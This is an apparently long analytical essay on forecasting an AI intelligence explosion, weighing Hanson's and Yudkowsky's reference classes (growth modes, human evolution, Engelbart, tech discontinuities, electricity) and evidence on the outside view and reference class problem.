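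*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a 2023 reply, objects that there is no rule for when to extrapolate growth modes. For example, the usual length of an economic transition has no bearing on whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would cause human extinction, but people only know this because they have already thought about what bombs do. Hanson answered in the comments that his critic called historical rates arbitrary while offering no other basis for estimating rates. He has a point, because "it could be anything" isn't an estimate. A rough estimate from two or three transitions may be better than none, as long as nobody treats the nine-day figure as a measurement.

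There may not be separate growth modes. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, accepts that growth since the Industrial Revolution has been far faster than before, but points out that this could come from continuous acceleration. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence for AI forecasts, quantifies that acceleration. Under steady exponential growth, an economy that doubles in size adds twice as much output per year as before. In the historical record, the yearly addition rose by a factor of 2^1.5 to 2^1.75, or about 2.8 to 3.4, each time the economy doubled. An economy that followed this rule from a growth rate of 1% a year would reach infinite size after about 200 years, which is impossible, but the rule allows for large accelerations without any new mode.

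Hanson compared his models with the best continuously accelerating curve, which had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favours his modes less than it appears to, because a model with three exponentials and two overlap settings has eight adjustable numbers, several more than a simple hyperbola. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an online discussion of this literature, says that Hanson and nearly everyone else working on the question never measured quality of fit systematically.

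### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky put more weight on an older event, the evolution of human intelligence. Humans built cities and reactors and chimpanzees did not, although human brains are only three or four times as large and most of their architecture looks the same. During the 2008 debate, he used this comparison to argue that natural selection had not run into sharply diminishing returns on intelligence. If it had, the last stretch up to humans should have needed a vastly larger brain, or vastly more selection, than everything before it. Selection on brain-related genes was stronger in the human line, but he saw no sign that it was a thousand times stronger.

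Applied to AI, the comparison suggests that a system could improve at an ordinary pace for years and then gain enormously from a few more improvements of the same size. It doesn't predict a date or a doubling time. It is also relevant to locality, because a single lineage ended up with nearly all the power and its nearest relatives got none.

Hanson replied that a factor of four was far from sufficient to rule out diminishing returns. The ratio measures only how much the input, brain size, grew. Calculating a return also requires knowing how much the output grew, on a scale that covers earlier steps as well, and nobody has such a scale for the minds of apes. The returns were very large if their brains made humans a thousand times more capable than chimpanzees, but they may have been small if most of the difference comes from what people have since learned from one another.

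*New report*, Yudkowsky's 2013 announcement of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, offers a more careful version of the argument that doesn't infer capability from brain size. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so selection should enlarge the brain only while the extra tissue adds more surviving offspring than its energy use takes away. Brains kept growing, which suggests that the marginal benefit of more brain was rising, presumably because the wiring had improved. This argument is better because it relies on fitness, which evolution does respond to. But fitness isn't the same as the ability to do science. As one reader had pointed out in 2008, the growing brains of early humans may have been getting better at attracting mates.

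Brain size alone can't explain the archaeological record. Scientific American's *An Unlikely Ascendancy* cites the biologist E. O. Wilson's estimate that the brain grew by about a tablespoonful every 100,000 years between two million and 250,000 years ago, or roughly a quarter of a litre in total. The same reader noted that stone tools barely changed during two periods of about a million years, and diversified only after *Homo sapiens* appeared. He inferred that intelligence improved suddenly at the end. The article adds that Neanderthals and other large-brained species seem to have achieved less.

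The main rival explanation is that useful knowledge built up over generations once people could learn from each other reliably enough, even though individual brains hardly changed. Hanson favours this cultural explanation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that the research on human uniqueness points to several modest brain improvements that made language and cultural evolution possible, with no clear difference in architecture. He said that evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates would change his mind.

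The two explanations lead to different forecasts, and a single event isn't enough evidence to tell which is right. If the jump came mostly from better brains, better AI designs might produce another one. If it came mostly from culture, it may not repeat, because a language model that has learned from a huge store of human writing already has much of the benefit. A surprise is still possible in that case, because AI systems can copy what they have learned much faster than a parent can teach a child.

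### Tools that improve tools

Engelbart's laboratory is a case of attempted self-improvement. Hanson stressed that its tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving those tools. He doubted that travelling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much, because he did not think Engelbart was held back by the lack of a few key insights. Hanson counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement among tools in all of human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. A small team is therefore very unlikely to start another.

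Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project was insufficiently recursive. According to the summary in *Seq Rerun Engelbart Insufficiently Recursive*, the computer mouse made people more productive, but did not make them much better at producing further gains in productivity. Suppose a new tool makes a team 10% better at its work, and each gain leads to another one-tenth as large, so that *k*, as in the chain reaction, is 0.1. The team gains 10%, then 1%, then 0.1%, and further rounds add almost nothing to the total of just over 11%. On this view, an AI that redesigned its own thinking would have a much higher *k*.

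This may well be true, but it isn't easy to check. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Recursion, Magic* asked whether an office worker with modern computer tools was really only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better computer tools. A harder question from the same discussion was why an innovation should count as recursive only when it changes the mind, since many innovations let people change things they previously had to take as given. Unless someone measures recursion separately from the outcome, people can explain away any failure as "insufficiently recursive". The natural measure would be how much faster Engelbart's team produced its second generation of tools than its first, but nobody in the debate had that figure.

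Another reader thought that Engelbart's plan had succeeded, though not for Engelbart himself. Engineers could not place two billion transistors on a chip without using earlier chips, and they rely on networks and software descended from the kind of tools he imagined. So the loop exists, but it runs through an entire industry and took decades. This favours Hanson on locality. The implications for speed are less clear, since people were still doing the thinking at every step.

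Engelbart was also just the person Hanson knew of who had come closest to the plan, so his case is one example rather than a sample. Hanson's article in IEEE Spectrum mentions another candidate, the Cyc project, which had spent 23 years entering millions of pieces of common sense into a computer, mostly by hand. The hope was that the system would eventually know enough to read for itself and learn faster the more it knew. Hanson thought a knowledge explosion was possible but hardly inevitable, and none followed. With Cyc there are two failures, still few enough that a forecaster should hesitate to infer a failure rate.

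### Sudden jumps and gradual trends

In 2020 AI Impacts published an investigation of discontinuous progress that covers a larger set of cases, from technologies unrelated to self-improvement. Its researchers gathered suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, found data on measures such as the size of ships or the power of explosives, and calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each advance represented. They called a jump large if it represented more than a century of progress. They found ten events across nearly forty trends that clearly passed this threshold.

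Ten jumps is a lot compared with two or three growth modes. But the researchers were looking for jumps, so their trends must contain more of them than technology in general does. Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were worth thousands of years of earlier progress in explosives when measured by energy per kilogram, but it is not clear that the first bombs were any advance in cost per unit of energy. A jump in a technical measure may also do very little for the people paying for it. The steamship *Great Eastern* was far larger than any ship before it, but it lost its owners a great deal of money.

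Hanson thinks that most progress isn't "lumpy" in this way. In the AI Impacts interview, he mentioned a series that tracks the best locomotive in the world from about 1800, in which the biggest jumps are a small fraction of the total. He also said that the most cited papers in a field account for a fairly small share of all its citations, and that this seems to hold in every field. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading human Go player in 2016, was a lump, but thought it was in line with the lumps of the previous 70 years of computing.

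Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion by thinking about incentives. He argues that before anyone can build a machine that does something extremely valuable, someone can usually build one that does it slightly worse, and companies will already be making money from that. He defines a "slow takeoff", in a passage quoted by AI Impacts, as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The word "slow" is misleading, because output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, about four times the rate of an economy that doubles every 15 years. Growth on the timetable in Hanson's 2008 article, which reaches an annual doubling within three years of a noticeable change, would only narrowly meet Christiano's definition, if at all.

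In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano said it would strike him as crazy if a project spent a billion dollars and then brought in a hundred billion a year, let alone if one spent a hundred million and took over the world. Yudkowsky asked whether that wasn't a fair description of early humans. Christiano had already argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology or pass on knowledge, so there was plenty of easy progress to make when selection did begin to favour these abilities. AI companies, by contrast, try to make every model as useful as they can, so they should leave fewer easy gains.

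This seems a good answer if the companies know what to aim for. They may be selecting strongly for what customers want this year and only weakly for the abilities that would let an AI run its own research programme. We would need evidence about the companies themselves to know whether they leave easy gains behind, because we can't infer that from the history of apes.

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of the exchange on how anyone could tell which of them was right. Yudkowsky thought that someone can always find a smooth line after the event, once they know which graph to draw. Christiano answered that if that were true, the two of them should disagree constantly about the near future. Christiano, who believed in gradual change, would give each proposed trend a higher chance of continuing than Yudkowsky would, and enough cases would show whose forecasts were better. He offered to bet on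 nearly anything. Yudkowsky replied that both of them would extend the same straight lines for the next few years, and that his own view predicted business as usual until the world began to end sharply.

Christiano had the stronger argument here, because a view that makes no distinctive predictions until the end gives other people no reason to adopt it before then. The view could still be true, since a threshold effect would look like an ordinary trend until a system reached the threshold, as it did to someone who watched Fermi's graph without knowing about neutrons. A smooth record is evidence against a jump only to the extent that an approaching jump would have left some earlier trace.

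### Electricity and other general-purpose technologies

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it finds uses across most of the economy, and the usual examples are steam power, electricity and computers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in this group. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Invention can move quickly, but the later stages move only as fast as institutions change, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

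Electricity is their main precedent. Many factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor, kept the old shafts and belts, and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. This took about forty years from the first power stations, because owners had to put up new buildings, retrain workers and learn to manage them differently.

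Hanson's growth data support part of this view. In IEEE Spectrum, he noted that world growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003 and that no particular technology had noticeably affected it, even though computers spread around the world in those years. He listed fire, writing, computers and plastics among the great innovations that did not change the basic growth rate of their era. A forecaster who classes AI with computers should therefore expect little acceleration, but Hanson's history also includes farming, and a forecaster who classes AI with that should expect a great deal.

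The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects rapid change, replied in July 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argued that people had adopted language models unusually fast, often without waiting for their employers. This is a fair challenge to the electricity comparison, since people can start using a chatbot without rebuilding their workplace. But casual use is the easiest kind, and an office where everyone drafts emails with AI may be at the same stage as the factory that had replaced its steam engine with one big electric motor.

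The argument has a bigger gap when applied to an intelligence explosion. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, adoption is slow outside the AI companies, but the loop that Good described could run inside one such company, which builds the tool, knows it better than any customer does and needs nobody's permission to use it. The share of Anthropic's research completed by AI systems rose rapidly during 2026, which does not look like a forty-year delay. However, Anthropic was reporting on itself, and a larger share of work done by AI does not necessarily mean faster research. Factory owners could also have reported that electricity was doing a quarter of the work well before it made them much more productive.

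In a joint article at the end of 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with critics from the AI Futures Project that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of artificial general intelligence. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. Both sides can therefore accept electricity as a precedent for the years before such a system exists, while disagreeing about how many years those are.

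A critic could add other cases, such as the failed prophecies of a new world that Yudkowsky mentions in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. The table lists the cases above. Gradual commercial progress has its own row because Christiano's argument rests more on incentives than on a count of events.

| Case | Number of instances | Quantity measured | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth modes | Two transitions between economies, or three with animal brains | Doubling time of world output | Output doubles every 9 to 16 days in Hanson's preferred model, and every three weeks to four years in his other one. No single project gets far ahead. |
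| Human evolution | One | Brain size, set against what the species achieved | A few modest improvements could bring an enormous gain in capability. No date or rate. |
| Tools that improve tools | One, or two with Cyc | How much a small team's tools improve its own tool-making | A small team does not outrun the rest of the world. |
| Sudden jumps | Ten large jumps in nearly forty trends | Years of earlier progress that one advance is worth | Large jumps happen, but they are uncommon and may not matter economically. |
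| Gradual commercial progress | No fixed count | World output and company revenue | Output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. |
| General-purpose technologies | A handful, with electricity as the main one | Time from invention to large gains in productivity | Large effects spread over decades. |

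## Decide which cases belong in the same class as AI

A list of cases gives a forecaster several conflicting answers, so the next step is to decide which of the cases AI belongs with. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and the outcome in question is more common in some than in others. For example, a 60-year-old man might both smoke and run marathons. If 1% of men his age die in a given year, the rate might be 2% among the smokers and 0.5% among the marathon runners. All three figures can be accurate, but they describe groups, and none is obviously his own chance of dying.

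In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a 60-year-old marathon runner who smokes will die within a year. If it has records of thousands of 60-year-old marathon runners who smoke, it can use that class. If it has only five, and all five survived the year, the death rate in the class is zero, but five records are too few to rely on. Narrowing the class makes its members more like him but leaves fewer of them. The insurer can go back to a broader class, such as smokers or marathon runners, but neither of these contains the other, so the rule gives no way to choose between them.

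A forecaster who applies the rule to AI soon runs out of cases. There are many new technologies, but only a handful of general-purpose technologies, which are more like AI. The closest class would be technologies that took over the research that improves them, and it has no completed cases.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the problem affects versions of all the main views of probability, including the view that probabilities are frequencies. Someone who treats probability as a share of equally possible outcomes has to decide how to divide up the outcomes, and someone who treats it as a physical tendency has to decide which features of the situation produce the tendency. Treating probability as a personal degree of belief doesn't help much either. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) accepts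 Hájek's argument and locates the real difficulty in working out which objective facts ought to constrain a person's beliefs. So a forecaster can't avoid the problem by saying that 10% is just how likely an intelligence explosion feels. Other people have no reason to care about the number unless it is based on some facts, and then they can ask why the forecaster chose those facts and not others.

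*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem efficiently across many individual predictions, though they can't solve it for any one individual. For example, a bank that scores a million borrowers can check its groupings against a million outcomes. Someone forecasting an intelligence explosion can't do this, because they have only one case and no outcome to check against.

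### Where the outside view has worked

Kahneman's story about the curriculum team is one anecdote, but psychologists have since run experiments. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. The 33 who finished while the researchers were keeping records had predicted 34 days on average and took 55.5. Only 30% of the students met their best estimate, and fewer than half met the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Their predictions were too early but still informative, because students who named later dates tended to finish later (the correlation was 0.77).

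In another of the experiments, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. They took the inside view. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about their plans for the task and 7% were about their own past experience.

In the next study, the most direct test of the outside view, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer recorded when they finished. A control group only predicted when they would finish. Before predicting, a second group recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group also recalled this, then worked out the date they would finish if they followed their usual habits and described a plausible way that could happen.

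| | Control | Recalled the past | Recalled it and linked it to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| Average error in either direction | 1.8 days | 2.0 days | 1.9 days |

Remembering past cases made no significant difference, but linking them to the present task removed the optimism. The prediction errors were still about as large as before, but they now fell on both sides of the actual outcome.

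A pure outside view would have done badly here. The students said that they usually finished such assignments 1.3 days before the deadline. If they had predicted that, they would have been about two and a half days too pessimistic on average, roughly twice the control group's error in the other direction. The past assignments were also a close match, because the researchers had asked about short assignments with specific deadlines. When Buehler and colleagues asked other people to predict when these students would finish, the observers made more use of past experience, and their predictions were too late.

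Other experiments give the method more support. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, a February 2010 essay by Yudkowsky, describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline. They actually finished one day before it, as they said they had with similar work in the past. Together, the results support using past cases to correct for optimism, but not relying on them alone.

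Infrastructure planners have much better records than students do. Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. On average, rail projects ran over budget by about 45%, bridges and tunnels by 34%, and roads by 20%. In Flyvbjerg's reference class forecasting, the planner looks up the overruns on completed projects of the same type, decides how much risk of a further overrun is acceptable, and adds the matching percentage to the estimate. This method requires many finished projects with comparable costs, and no such records exist for companies that have handed their research over to AI.

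Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong (2007) tested looser comparisons, which are more like the ones people make about AI. They asked experts to predict decisions made in eight real conflicts. Experts who relied on their own judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Others listed similar conflicts, rated how similar each one was, and noted which possible decision its outcome matched. An administrator then derived forecasts from their notes, and these were right 46% of the time. Accuracy was 60% among experts who could think of at least two similar conflicts and had direct experience of the closest one. So structured analogies can help even when the class is small. But the experts were choosing from a short list of possible decisions, and the most accurate group had direct experience of a similar conflict, whereas no forecaster has direct experience of anything close to an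 intelligence explosion.

The largest body of evidence comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training consistently improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6 to 11% over four years. A Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a forecaster gives and what happens, so lower is better. A 10% improvement would lower a score of 0.30 to 0.27. The training encouraged people to look for comparison classes, but also to average several estimates and guard against overconfidence, so the improvement can't be attributed to comparison classes alone. The tournaments also asked questions that history helps answer, such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012, and these resolved soon enough for forecasters to learn from their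 mistakes.

A commenter on *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* cited older work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that simple statistical models generally beat experts at forecasting politics and foreign affairs. Experts who reasoned from a coherent ideology did particularly badly. This is the best evidence that the outside view works beyond cases like homework and bridges, and it is a reason to worry about AI forecasts based on a single grand theory. But it is evidence for simple models of frequent events, and it offers no guidance on how to forecast from two or three transitions spread over two million years.

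### Reference class tennis

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how widely the outside view applies in a mailing-list exchange three years before their debate on *Overcoming Bias*. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that nothing in the past was similar enough to the arrival of AI to permit an outside view. He thought the method needed data that came close to repeated, independent draws from a single distribution. The right class had been obvious in the curriculum story, but he thought that when it isn't, people tend to choose their analogies after deciding what the answer ought to be.

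Hanson proposed a class anyway, made up of past predictions of events that the forecasters had called unprecedented. Researchers could count how many of the events happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky asked why they should use that class instead of predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had a ready-made list for Hanson's class, so whoever compiled one would have to judge what belonged, and would more easily remember the cases that suited their thesis.

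In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) answered that people can analyze any set of data statistically. He thought inside views fail so often that a rough outside view usually does much better. He also quoted Kahneman and Lovallo on the habit of treating each problem as unique. Yudkowsky's worry about biased lists is a good one, but Hanson's class would still be worth having. The worry is a reason to have somebody neutral compile the list, which neither man suggested.

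In January 2010, a blogger known as taw chose a much harsher class. *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* groups belief in the Singularity, a term Yudkowsky usually used for an intelligence explosion, with beliefs in the coming of a new world, whether good or evil. According to taw, this class is huge and has a consistent success rate of 0%, and beliefs in almost omnipotent beings have done no better. So taw gave the Singularity a very low probability and invited readers to find a convincing class that would make it likely.

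The argument has some force. Many people have sincerely announced the end of the world as they knew it, for reasons that seemed good to them, and anyone persuaded by similar reasons should remember that. But taw's class consists of beliefs, while Hanson's growth transitions are events. We can use the record of past prophets to judge how far to trust a new one, but not to estimate how often economies change their growth rate. That record should count for less once there is evidence that doesn't depend on trusting anyone.

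The figure of 0% also depends on what taw leaves out. taw dismissed some real changes that came up in the discussion because they had been slow and gradual. If only sudden transformations count as successes, people in 1700 who expected science to remake the world were wrong, even though science did remake it. taw also didn't list the members of the class or say how many there were.

Another example in the post shows how easily a class can change. taw also dismissed cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, because promises of eternal life have always failed. One reader proposed a different class, technologies that let people recover from what doctors once considered irreversible death, such as heart transplants and resuscitation. The same reader then objected that these examples all concern the heart, which is basically a pump, whereas cryonics has to preserve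 a brain. Someone else mentioned people who had drowned in icy water and recovered after as much as an hour without air. The argument over classes depended mostly on facts about hearts and brains.

Yudkowsky replied to taw with a parody. He assigned taw's scepticism to the class of "beliefs the future will be just like the past", which he said also had a success rate of zero, and wrote "PONG". In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* he called this reference class tennis. If he had to choose a class, he would put self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human design after billions of years of evolution, and conclude that people who expect things to carry on much as before end up looking far too conservative. But he thought somebody could claim victory whatever happened. If one AI raced ahead of the world, they could say AI had been like the origin of life; if the whole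 economy sped up, like farming; and if nothing happened, like the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel.

Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had portrayed him as trying to end the conversation. He had written far more on the subject than one projection from growth transitions, and he saw inside and outside views as a continuum. He thought the main question was how well grounded each side's abstractions were. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson didn't usually try to halt arguments, but thought he had tried to in June 2008, when he told readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next transition as an exception.

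They then had the same problem with aliens. Hanson thought the obvious outside view of meeting aliens was the record of past contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't extrapolate the trend in those contacts, which had become more peaceful as technology advanced, and predict very peaceful aliens. Yudkowsky thought Hanson reasoned in much this way when he predicted that AIs would trade with humans. So two people can agree on a class and still disagree about whether to use its average or its trend.

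### Balls from the same barrel

Yudkowsky suggested that the outside view applies when the new case differs from past cases no more than they differ from each other. He compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones. A student's next essay, for example, easily meets this test when compared with the student's earlier essays. In the comments on a later post, he made this his first rule and said that anyone who breaks it is drawing an analogy rather than taking an outside view.

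One of taw's readers had given a good explanation of why such a rule might work. Things that people group by visible features usually share hidden features too, and the hidden features determine what happens. For example, essays that look alike tend to come from students who procrastinate in the same way. If a new case looks different, we have less reason to expect it to share the hidden features.

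The rule is less strict than it sounds, because the more varied a class is, the more easily a new case qualifies. Hanson's class includes the growth of animal brains, the spread of farming and the building of factories, which have very little in common. Someone could reasonably say that AI differs no more from farming than farming does from the growth of animal brains, and the class would then pass. taw's class would pass too, since it mixes ancient apocalypses with many later hopes. Yudkowsky's own pair, the origin of life and the arrival of human design, are so unlike each other that almost anything could join them.

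The barrel comparison's second condition, that there should be many past cases, helps with some of this. A large, mixed class gives a wide spread of outcomes that the forecaster can report, whereas with only two members nobody knows how wide the spread is. No one has written down a version of any class proposed for AI that meets both conditions.

A forecaster also has to decide which differences put a case outside the class. AI may well belong with farming and industry if the comparison is about how much growth sped up, but not if it is about who does the thinking, because humans did the thinking in the other two. Yudkowsky wrote that taw's use of the outside view looked closer to the analogies of Greek philosophers by "my own similarity metric", which concedes that someone else could use a different one. A commenter on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, an earlier post in the dispute,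 made the same complaint from the other side, saying that similarities that look superficial to one person may look causal to somebody who knows the right abstractions.

The rule is still useful for catching bad comparisons. If AI differs from every past case in the class in some feature that plausibly drives the outcome, the forecaster shouldn't quote the class's frequency as though it had been measured for AI. Finding out which features drive the outcome is a separate check that requires evidence about causes.

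A reader of *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* pointed out that people had expected coal shortages in the 1890s and food shortages in the 1960s to end economic growth. Other 20-year periods since 1800 would have suggested, correctly, that the economy would keep growing at 2–3% a year. Yudkowsky called this and the reader's other cases good examples, though perhaps cherry-picked, and asked how the outside view would have done on nuclear weapons, powered flight or the internet. The reader answered that none of those had changed the larger trend. This seems right, and it narrows the disagreement, because 20-year periods are a good class for forecasting total output but a poor one for forecasting particular inventions. The class is also small, with only about ten non-overlapping periods between 1800 and the time of the discussion, and human researchers supplied the new ideas in all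 of them.

### When to allow an exception

The usual reply is that everybody thinks their own case is special, like the software managers in *The Outside View's Domain*. Hanson made a similar point in 2008 by recalling the dot-com boom, when the old rules of business supposedly no longer applied.

Experimental evidence supports this too. When Buehler and colleagues asked students why they had finished the tutorial late or on time, those who were late rated their reasons as more temporary (4.5 on a seven-point scale, against 3.0) and more specific to that kind of task (4.2 against 3.1) than those who were on time. In the think-aloud experiment, students also gave more temporary and specific causes for their own past lateness than for a friend's. People who dismiss each failure like this never build up a record that they have to take seriously.

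The collapse of the Soviet Union shows that the habit applies to events as well as essays. taw cited it as an event that many people now call inevitable but almost nobody predicted. A reader objected that everyone he had known in the intelligence community in the late 1980s gave the Soviet Union ten years at most. Hanson asked whether anybody had documented this. The reader made enquiries and reported plenty of stories about water-cooler conversations, but only two people who had made firm predictions, one of them partly after the fact.

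But a rule against all exceptions would be a mistake. The students with the tutorial were right to expect to beat their record, and only overestimated by how much. A character in *The Outside View's Domain* points out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew although every earlier flying machine had failed, and that engineers can calculate in advance how a bridge unlike any other will behave. His opponent replies that we should trust such calculations where they have worked many times before. This is sensible, but no method of calculating how an intelligence explosion would unfold has a track record, so forecasters of one have little to trust.

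One way to judge a claimed exception is to ask whether people in the past cases could truthfully have made the same claim. A software manager may have excellent programmers, but so did many managers whose projects were late. No earlier economy or laboratory could truthfully have claimed that AI would do its research, so this difference is real, though not necessarily important. The first farmers could also have claimed that nobody before them had lived by growing food, and the first computer engineers that no earlier machine handled information as theirs did. Growth sped up after farming began, but world growth hardly changed after computers arrived.

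### Many methods under one name

Part of the dispute arises because people use "outside view" to mean different things. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, listed the uses he had heard. They included forecasting from a reference class, extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts or to the crowd, correcting for a suspected bias, and starting from a low probability that was not derived from any data. Some people used the term for the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction to be true. One well-known model of when advanced AI would arrive appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class.

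The experiments tested only some of these methods. Students who used their past completion times made less biased predictions, but that doesn't show that anyone should lower their estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion because the idea sounds strange. Kokotajlo thought that people were using the good reputation of reference classes to justify habits that had not been shown to work. He had once recommended the outside view himself, but now proposed that people drop the term and name the method they were using.

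His critics had two reasonable objections. Yudkowsky predicted that people would start calling everything "reference class forecasting" instead. Another commenter had not found the ambiguity much of a problem, since people usually mention which trend or survey they have in mind, and thought that most intellectuals still paid too little attention to past cases. This commenter preferred "an outside view" to "the outside view". That small change would help, because "the" implies that there is only one. But Kokotajlo's remedy is better for a written forecast, where readers can't ask what the author meant. They need a statement like "I extended the trend in computing power", rather than "on the outside view", to know what to check.

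### Rules for choosing a class

The first rule is to define the class before looking at the outcomes. The forecaster writes down the criteria for membership, preferably without mentioning the result, and then asks someone with no stake in the answer to list the cases. That rules out "sudden speed-ups in growth", the class Yudkowsky objected to in 2008, because its definition includes the result. "Inventions that took over the work that most limited production" would be better. It might include the power loom and the tractor, and it also admits inventions that changed very little. People will still argue about borderline cases, but they will do so before they know which side each case helps.

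A forecaster should also report at least two rival classes, including one that an opponent would choose. For example, someone who favors the growth transitions, which suggest an economy that doubles in weeks or months, should also report general-purpose technologies, which suggest decades of gradual change. These answers are so far apart that the choice of class accounts for most of the forecast, and readers can't see this if they are shown only one.

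Finally, the forecaster should state the number of cases in the class. If an outcome has never occurred in three independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as 63%, since at that rate there would be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none. With 30 cases that ceiling falls to about 10%, and with 300 it falls to about 1%. But taw warned that historical samples are almost never independent. Each growth transition may have needed the one before it, so two or three of them provide less evidence than two or three unrelated cases would. Failed prophecies often copy one another, so a thousand of them may amount to far fewer separate tests. taw's class could well be large enough to justify a low probability, but without a count nobody can tell whether that means one in fifty or one in ten thousand.

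## Test the concept on data it was not built from

Every reference class depends on a concept that picks out its members, and a concept can fit the cases that inspired it but fail on others. In *Test Near, Apply Far*, a post from the 2008 debate, Hanson proposed that people show a concept works on things they can observe before using it on something remote, such as machines that do their own research.

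Companies often asked Hanson whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast distant topics. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted it should test the markets on questions where many similar forecasts come due soon and can be compared with forecasts from other methods. Similarly, someone with a theory of how Newton and Einstein made their great leaps should look for the same process in more ordinary insights, because we know so little about a few extreme geniuses.

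His reason was that concepts are far too easy to invent. Only testing separates the useful ones from the rest, and testing is easiest where people already know a lot.

One reader replied that physics had often worked the other way round, since Newton and Einstein could test their theories more easily on distant objects than on nearby ones. But astronomers had records of the planets' movements, which made planets "near" in the sense that matters here. Another reader raised a harder objection, that a test over a short period can confirm something that is about to stop being true if the subject changes daily like the weather rather than staying constant like gravity. So passing a nearby test is not enough without some reason to think the same causes operate in the remote case.

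Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would have anticipated the arrival of human intelligence using only concepts that someone could have tested beforehand. Hanson said it was very hard to know what evidence an observer at the time would have had, and accepted that it might not have been enough. So his rule can leave a forecaster with no usable concept. The right response then is low confidence, not a prediction that nothing unusual will happen.

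### Ways to vet a concept

Hanson says in *Vet Abstractions* that there is no general recipe for vetting abstractions. His simplest check is to compare them with examples. Someone who believes better instruments speed up research could look at laboratories that acquired them. People can also start from patterns in the examples and ask which concepts fit those patterns.

Other checks use the symmetries a concept implies or its overlap with other concepts. For example, a model that counts only total hours of research treats ten people working for one year as equal to one person working for ten, and real projects can show whether that is true. When one concept includes another, a forecaster can apply both to the same case. Yudkowsky's idea of optimisation includes natural selection, so any claim about all optimisers should agree with what biologists know about selection. Growth economics and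 the chain reaction also overlap, because both describe progress that feeds further progress. If their predictions for the same project differ, at least one omits something important.

These comparisons are good at exposing contradictions, but several concepts can be consistent with one another and all be wrong. Only the checks against examples can reveal that, and only if the examples are not the ones the concept was built from.

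### When several concepts fit the same data

Yudkowsky accepted part of Hanson's rule. He wrote that, when possible, he used concepts that people could check against history, for instance by comparing animals with large and small brains. But he considered this only one of many methods, because of the problem of underconstraint. He added that he could make his own case look better verified by leaving out everything except the steep rise in ability at the human level, because he would then seem to be reporting a historical fact.

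His first example came from endogenous growth theory, the branch of economics his readers had recommended. Some of its models, in work associated with the economist Martin Weitzman, treat new ideas as combinations of old ones. Combining *N* ideas three at a time gives *N*(*N* − 1)(*N* − 2)/6 combinations, or about 166 million for 1,000 ideas. In these models, nobody could explore that many, so growth depends on the number of explorers rather than the supply of ideas.

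Yudkowsky complained that nobody had run an experiment to watch ideas recombining, and that anyone who tried to build an AI on the theory that ideas recombine would soon find it useless. He mainly objected that the models use only the conclusion that there are more ideas than people to explore them. Growth data can support that conclusion but not the formula behind it.

An untested detail of a concept can have no effect on past data and still change the forecast, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that there are 1,000 ideas to combine, and that 1,000 researchers each test one combination a year. If ideas combine in pairs, there are about 500,000 combinations, which would last about 500 years. If they combine in threes, the supply would last about 166,000 years. A century of data would look the same in either case. Now suppose that AI systems test a million combinations a year.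 Leaving aside any new ideas that the search adds, the pairs would run out in about six months and the threes in about 166 years.

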